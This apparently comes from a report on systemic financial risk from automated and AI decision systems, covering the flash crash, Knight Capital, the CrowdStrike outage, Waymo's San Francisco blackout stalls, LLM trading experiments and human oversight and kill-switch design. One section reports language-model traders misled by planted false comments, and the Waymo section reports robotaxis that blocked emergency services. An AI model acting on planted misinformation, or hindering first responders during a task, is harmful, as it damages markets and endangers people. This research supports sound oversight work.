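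Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which bought the previous day's losers and bet against the previous day's winners. The strategy lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on the three days, then gained 5.9% on the fourth. With the borrowing they considered typical, each figure would have been four times as large, and a fund would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days.

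Their explanation is that at least one large fund sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales hurt other funds with similar positions, which then sold too. The rebound on the fourth day supports this, since prices should recover if forced sales, rather than changes at the companies, had moved them. But the explanation is an inference from public share prices, because the funds did not publish their trades.

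A similar but much milder episode seems to have occurred recently. In November 2026 the Bank of England reported that hedge funds that had borrowed heavily were pursuing similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. Market contacts suggested that funds cutting their debts had contributed to a rise in French bond yields, though little of this spread to other markets.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

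On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9% including losses from earlier in the day, and recovered much of the fall within minutes. In a joint report that September, the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash largely to the interaction between one selling algorithm and high-speed trading firms.

A fund company had used the algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1bn. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

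This trading raised the volume without adding many real buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, an algorithm with this rule raises its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if the extra trades are all between the same few firms. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. As buyers withdrew, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their level moments before. Prices began to recover only after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

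The exchange disputed how much this one seller mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that day without intending to fill them. Whatever the seller's share of the blame, an ordinary backtest would miss the loop between volume and sales, because it uses recorded volumes, which don't change when the algorithm sells. To catch the loop, the tester needs simulated traders who respond to the algorithm's orders.

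### Failure of a shared supplier

Models can also fail together without affecting one another's prices. Suppose twenty lenders use the same service to check applicants' incomes, and all have contracts with the same backup company, which can handle only five lenders at once. Each lender tests the backup by switching to it for an afternoon, and each test succeeds. When the main service fails, all twenty lenders switch at the same time, and the backup fails too.

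The lenders' own risk estimates would not reveal the problem. If the main service fails on one day in 100, each lender correctly records a 1% daily risk, the same as if it had its own supplier. But with one shared supplier, all twenty lenders lose the service on the same day three or four times a year, which would practically never happen with twenty independent suppliers. To find this out, someone has to ask every lender to name its suppliers and backups, then add up the demand on each.

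The largest recent example involved security software rather than a decision model. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

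CrowdStrike had tested this type of update, but with files that accepted anything as the 21st input value. The software never looked for that value, so the tests passed even though it had received only 20. The file that caused the crash made the software check the 21st. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, most customers would have avoided the crash. The company later introduced staged releases for such files.

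Firms that rent the same language model are exposed in a similar way. If an update makes the model rate irregular income as slightly riskier, every lender that uses it starts rejecting more waiters and taxi drivers on the same day, and an applicant whom one lender rejects can't simply go to another. This failure may be harder to notice than a crash because each lender sees only a small fall in approvals.

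Authorities are increasingly worried about this dependence. The Bank of England said that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial firms should not rely on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). A second provider helps only if it has the capacity to serve all the firms that plan to switch to it.

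### Experiments with language models as traders

Researchers have begun to test whether language models would start or worsen a selling spiral. Their results look contradictory at first.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, took an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London and repeated it with four AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In one version of the experiment, the price responds fully to each trade, and traders should always follow their own signals. In the other, the price responds slowly, and copying other traders can be profitable.

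| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Price responds fully: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price responds fully: traded one way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price responds slowly: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price responds slowly: traded one way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

When the models ignored their signals, they always traded against the crowd, which was partly a mistake. Suppose two traders have bought and the price has risen to 84. A trader with a good signal should combine it with the evidence from those purchases, value the asset at about 93, and buy. The models usually considered only their own signal, which gives a value of 70, so they sold. They herded less than people partly because they failed to learn from other traders.

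Hansen and Lee also got the models to herd by telling them when copying the crowd would be profitable. In the slow-price version, the models then copied the crowd in 47% of decisions. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes a trading agent for profit could therefore train it to herd without intending to.

The labels on the signals also affected trading. In one variation, where red meant good news and green meant bad news, the models traded in the wrong direction in about a quarter of decisions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest reasoner of the four, behaved much as before, so newer models may be less prone to this error.

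*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studied price bubbles instead. Traders exchanged an asset for 30 rounds. It paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, and cash earned 5% interest, so the asset was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout. In 19 markets of human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from this value, a large bubble. In markets of 20 copies of one model, the typical gap was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Two stayed near 14, but the third produced a bubble, though a smaller one than human traders usually produce. Three runs are too few to estimate how often mixed markets produce bubbles.

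### More capable models and shared errors

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models make the same errors. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations, five times each. For each model, they estimated how its orders normally respond to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then compared the part of the orders that this gap does not explain across all 21 pairs of models.

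The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Average scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs. Whether the same company had made both models had no clear effect. This suggests that firms can't avoid shared errors just by renting models from different companies. However, the evidence is weaker than 21 separate comparisons would provide, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and one unusual model affects six pairs.

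Shared errors matter because they do not average out. If N models have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. Ten such models would have a variance of 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. If their errors were independent, a thousand models would have a variance of only 0.00002.

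Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They varied the shares of traders that were language models and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. Each run used copies of a single model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models saw a fairly accurate estimate of the true value, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their share rose. When they made up the whole market, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1.

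In another experiment, every model also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, a model that takes a quarter off the estimate values the asset at 90, so it sells when it should buy. With language models as the only traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models did so every time when the comments were neutral.

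The false comments also instructed the models to trade on the lower value, so the result may partly measure how readily they follow instructions. Because each market contained copies of one model, the experiment can't show how much harm different models would do by making similar errors. The paper gives reasonable evidence that capable models respond similarly and that shared misinformation can turn a stabilising group of traders into a destabilising one, but it doesn't connect the two findings in a single market.

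### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of herding. Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding only if it ignores its own signal to follow others. If a hundred agents receive the same bad news and all sell without copying each other, none is herding in this sense, but the price falls as far as if they had copied each other. In the slow-price version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, three of the four models followed the signal every time. Such models would all do the same thing if they received the same signal. Low herding in this sense is therefore compatible with the similarity that Ross and colleagues found.

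The experiments also gave traders different kinds of information. Hansen and Lee gave traders separate signals, some right and some wrong, so traders who followed them didn't all make the same errors. Henning and colleagues gave everyone the figures needed to calculate the true value. Ross and colleagues gave everyone the same false commentary. The models did well when they had good information or independent errors, and badly when they all received the same bad information. A tester should therefore run a trading agent with both separate and shared errors in its news feed.

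How AI systems react together also depends on the type of AI. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Some investors were language models, and others used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a program that loses money by staying in the fund a few times stops trying that option, so it never learns that staying usually pays. The language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they were hard to predict when the fund's condition was middling. Results for language models therefore don't apply to the reinforcement-learning systems that trading firms may already use.

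### What a simulated market leaves out

The traders in these experiments do not seem to have debts that force them to sell. In the selling spiral, debt turns a 2% fall into a 10% fall, so an experiment without it leaves out the main mechanism. Most of the simulated markets also contain only one asset. A real fund that loses money on mortgages may sell shares it holds in other companies, as probably happened in August 2007, and this spreads the losses to a market where nothing was wrong.

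Agents in an experiment also receive nearly identical instructions, whereas real firms would give their agents different data, goals and limits, which could make real agents less alike than simulated ones. But a real market contains people who try to profit from predictable agents, for example by planting false news. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such features could make the effects larger or smaller.

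Nobody can yet check these simulations against a market full of AI agents, because no such market exists. In November 2026 traders said agentic trading was a long way off (St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). In April the Bank of England saw no sign that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though Breeden warned that the risk could grow rapidly. Simpler algorithms are already common enough to test, and a very simple one set off a crash in 2010.

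### The British dispute over AI stress tests

The Treasury Committee had good reason to call for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026, because no firm can discover from its own tests how its model would interact with other firms' models. An authority has to organise a joint test. The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee their services to financial firms. The regulators had published final rules for such providers in November 2024, but by April 2026 the government had not designated any.

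Breeden accepted in her reply that stress tests are useful for understanding AI. She said the Bank was analysing a range of scenarios for how AI could affect markets and the economy, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. The Bank could also use its simulations of trading agents to explore whether giving agents different objectives would reduce herding. She did not promise a separate AI stress test of the kind the committee had requested.

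The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed her main criticism at the Treasury (CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). A Treasury minister said the government expected to decide on the first designations that year. The Bank had clearly done more than wait and see, but the committee had asked for a test, and most of the work Breeden described was research, monitoring and discussion with firms. In June Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they all responded alike to similar prompts, and that they might need tighter regulation (The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026)).

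### Tests run, under way and planned

The Bank has completed one exercise on how firms' reactions combine, the system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023–2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described what they would do in a sudden market shock, and the Bank checked whether their plans were compatible. Some funds had planned to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend. No single firm could have found this mismatch, which is the same fault as twenty lenders relying on one small backup. The exercise did not run the firms' decision models together.

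In October 2026, a group of British financial firms and authorities simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter. The exercise tested their response to the failure of a shared supplier, not herding.

Work on herding is still at the research stage. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a study of language models as portfolio managers with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market for comparing the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and for finding conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS also plans to study how stress amplifies the agents' behaviour and whether authorities could change it. No results seem to have appeared yet. By October the Bank of England was running a second system-wide exercise, on private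 markets (Claims Journal).

Most of the planned tests concern cyberattacks and disruption. In December, British authorities will practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable models). The Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector restore services after such incidents. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier models' cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

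Other countries have similar plans. Australia's financial regulator will run its first stress tests of AI risks in 2027 (UA.News' *Australia’s APRA to conduct AI risk stress tests*). Finance ministers and central bank governors from the G7 group of large economies agreed in October to hold discussion-based exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks (The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has urged firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once (Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

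A system-wide test of AI's effect on markets, the closest match to the committee's request, was still only under discussion in October. The Bank could run one by giving every firm the same opening scenario and having each feed it to a copy of its real models. The Bank would calculate new prices from the resulting orders, send them back to the firms and repeat the process until the selling stopped or prices collapsed. Firms would not have to reveal how their models work, only what they bought and sold. The weakest part would be the price calculation, because the Bank would have to guess how many outside investors would buy, and at what price.

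## Human oversight that can stop a cascade

The loss from a cascading failure, where one fault causes others, depends largely on how soon someone stops it. Firms often rely on a human overseer to do this, but a person can stop a failing system only under certain conditions.

### What an overseer needs

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that measurably improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Take the lender whose model keeps approving staff of restaurants that have just closed. To stop it, someone needs five things:

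1. They have to notice the fault. Many firms expect a system to hand unusual cases to a person, which the TechDispatch lists as a flawed assumption. This model sees ordinary payslips, so it hands over nothing.
2. They have to understand the fault well enough to choose a response. If staff see only a rise in missed payments, they may blame the debt collectors.
3. They need the authority to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding a system should not harm the career of someone whose employer counts the cases they process.
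4. They have to act in time. A committee that meets on Thursdays cannot stop Monday's loans.
5. They need a fallback. If the only alternative is to turn every applicant away, a manager may leave a faulty model running.

If each of these is in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are in place only 59% of the time.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it failed.

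In late July, Knight installed new code on SMARS's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped sending orders once it had enough. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function, so it would now send orders indefinitely.

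| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending staff e-mails that mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly and the eighth sends orders without stopping. Senior staff see a large position building up in one account. |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the cause while SMARS keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then start running Power Peg too. |
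| About 10:15 | The orders stop. |

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5bn of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15bn. It lost over $460m, or about $10m a minute.

The account had a limit of $2m, but no automatic control enforced it. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2m within the first second, and an enforced firm-wide limit of $100m would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. The loss would then have been about $7m if it had grown in proportion to the position.

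Knight missed its best chance to notice the fault early because it had not designed the e-mails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw the position at the open but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account mixed positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen also lagged behind events and did not show the limits.

The most damaging gap was probably that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect SMARS, which staff could have done without knowing the cause of the problem. Knight also returned to the previous version of the software, a standard response to a bad update, but that version contained the fault.

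### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that its cars detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for some hours. Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level at about 5pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55pm. Between noon and 11pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though not all were caused by dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

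SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to have counted stops as cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But according to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services that same evening, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and at least one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also blames the loss of the mobile network, which Waymo did not mention in its filing.

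Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet, which numbered 3,000 cars in February (Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026)). One person for every 43 cars may be plenty if the cars need help at different times. But if all 829 cars in one city ask at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about six minutes, even if all 70 staff ignore every other city. A firm that sets staffing from an average day assumes that requests are independent, but they aren't during a power cut.

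Waiting for a person's guidance is a reasonable precaution for one car, but it causes harm when hundreds of cars do it at once. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about unlit traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as having lost power, so that its cars ask for help less often. Marking the area is probably better than hiring more staff because it removes the surge in requests, but it works only for power cuts.

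Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says regulators should require proof that robotaxi operators can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for backup remote staff (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Under a new rule, California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

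### How long a person takes

Suppose a retailer's system normally places 200 orders a day. A fault makes it place 50 a second, each losing £40, so the retailer loses £2,000 a second. An employee sees the alert after one minute, spends two minutes diagnosing the fault, one reaching a manager and one switching the system off. The retailer loses £600,000 in those five minutes, and would still lose £300,000 if staff reacted twice as fast. A ceiling of 1,000 orders a day would have stopped the system within 20 seconds and limited the loss to at most £40,000.

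The retailer could instead have someone approve every order. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 200 orders a day would take 100 minutes. During the fault, bad orders would pile up at 3,000 a minute, but none would go out unless a reviewer started approving them in bulk. Approval is therefore safe when waiting does little harm, but a long queue adds to the harm when waiting is dangerous, as it was for cars in an intersection.

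Under supervision, the system acts unless someone steps in, so losses grow until someone does. Supervision suits slow failures, such as a gradual rise in missed loan payments.

An automatic limit acts quickly because people have made the decision beforehand, but it catches only what they chose to measure. If the fault spoils the usual 200 orders a day instead of adding new ones, the retailer loses £8,000 a day and never reaches the ceiling. The lender's model could fail unnoticed in the same way, because it approves the same 10,000 people in a slump as in a normal quarter. A limit on losses would eventually catch both faults, but for loans that could take months, while someone who hears that the restaurants have closed could act the same day.

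### Automatic controls and needless halts

A position limit caps how much a firm can hold or owe, and a kill switch stops everything at once, usually on a person's command. Like circuit breakers, they work best at the last point before decisions leave the firm. Knight had controls on incoming orders, but the fault arose in the system that sent orders out.

A kill switch also has to cancel orders the system has already sent, and it should work even if the main system has frozen. It does not undo past decisions. When Knight's orders stopped, the firm still had over $6bn of unwanted positions.

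Needless halts also cost money. If the retailer's system suffers the fault once every two years, the ceiling of 1,000 orders saves £560,000 each time, or an average of £280,000 a year. If a needless halt costs £5,000 in delayed orders, the ceiling is worth having even with 50 of them a year. Lowering it to 300 would save another £14,000 a year, but three extra needless halts would cancel that gain.

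Some halts cause harm that is hard to measure in money, such as a delayed ambulance. A threshold can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Share prices were already falling for other reasons, so the rule may have caused only part of the decline. A fall like the 2010 flash crash can also deepen if many firms' own controls simultaneously stop them from buying.

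A firm can reduce these costs by slowing a system before stopping it. The retailer could require approval for each order after the 400th and stop the system at the 1,000th. For a physical system, the designers also have to define a safe way to stop. A taxi should pull over, for example, because waiting in an intersection does far more harm.

### How well people catch a model's errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

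In some experiments, wrong AI advice had a small effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

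The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The effect can be much larger in cases where the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Reviewers of a model that has worked for years and then fails in a crisis are in a similar position, though 12 errors in 40 is far more than a firm would see in normal times.

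AI advice can still be worth having. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, the advice helps overall if the AI is right more than 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. A model that is right 90% of the time in a calm year is well above both thresholds, but an unprecedented event could push its accuracy below them in the cases that matter most.

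Explanations do not reliably protect people from an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI cut the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. It also cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, which found possible but very uncertain benefits that depended on the task.

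The evidence closest to lending comes from Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they rejected it often, but they were no more likely to reject it when the AI was biased.

Agents are harder to check because the error may be in any one of many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but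 were not meaningfully more accurate. A firm therefore shouldn't judge its reviews by how confident the reviewers are.

Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

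### Which decisions to leave to people

In *Agents of change*, a conference speech in June, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. She also asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but did not propose a rule.

A firm whose agent makes 10,000 payments a day would need 42 full-time reviewers to check every payment at two minutes each. If 50 of those payments exceed £20,000, one person could check those 50 in under two hours.

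There is still a good case for keeping people involved in key decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used extra information well, while other judges did worse. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends that a loan officer or risk manager keep the final say on bank loans and be able to pause the model if it shows systematic bias. This is manageable for a bank that handles a few hundred loans a day.

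*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they are running as well as review the results, because reviews can miss errors and some actions cannot be reversed. This argument is strongest for decisions that are few, large or hard to undo. For other decisions, people are probably more useful setting the limits that stop a system and deciding when to restart it.

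### Article 14 and the trading rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

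These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A retailer's ordering model or a fund's trading model would not normally count as high-risk, even if it could lose a lot of money.

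Trading has older and more specific rules. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a clearly wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12m to settle the first case under the rule (SEC (2013)).

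Since January 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Each year the firms must also test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This is a useful minimum, but twice the peak of a calm six months may be far below the volume in a crisis.

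### Rehearsing a shutdown

A firm can find out whether its overseers could stop a failing model by having them practise. A drill for the lender might go as follows:

1. Choose a failure that the stress test found, such as payslips that no longer reflect income. Write down the right response and how much time staff have.
2. Start the failure in a copy of the system, without telling the staff on duty when it will happen.
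3. Record when they notice it, when someone decides to stop the model, and when the last decision goes out.
4. Have one branch process real applications by hand for a day.
5. Restart the model in stages, and check that no test data or settings remain in the live system.

Knight shows why the last check matters. In October 2011 it ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5m. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

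The times recorded in step 3 show where to spend money. Suppose staff take three minutes to notice the failure, 14 to get permission to stop the model and one to stop it. A better alarm can save at most three minutes. Letting the duty manager stop the model without asking anyone could save most of the 14.

The day of manual work tests whether the fallback works as well as the lender planned. If the lender expects 20 staff to handle 15 applications each, but they average nine because most have not done the job for years, they will process 180 a day instead of 300. The lender should also check a sample of their decisions, since people under pressure may approve applicants just to clear the backlog.

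Some drills should include people outside the firm. A taxi company could ask the fire service to call its hotline during a simulated power cut and time how long it takes to get through. Other drills should take place at night or when the usual manager is away.

Between drills, the lender can test reviewers by adding applications that it knows the model got wrong, while making sure none leads to a real loan. If the reviewers catch 30 of 50, their catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 74%.

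Half the drills should show unusual but harmless conditions, such as a rush of good applicants after a competitor closes, because a team that stops the model at every alarm would do well if every drill contained a fault. If the team stops nine out of ten faulty models but also four out of ten healthy ones, it needs clearer criteria for stopping. Even if the team succeeds in all ten of ten drills, its chance of failing the next one could be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound). That bound may not hold in a real emergency, because the faults in the drills were chosen in advance.
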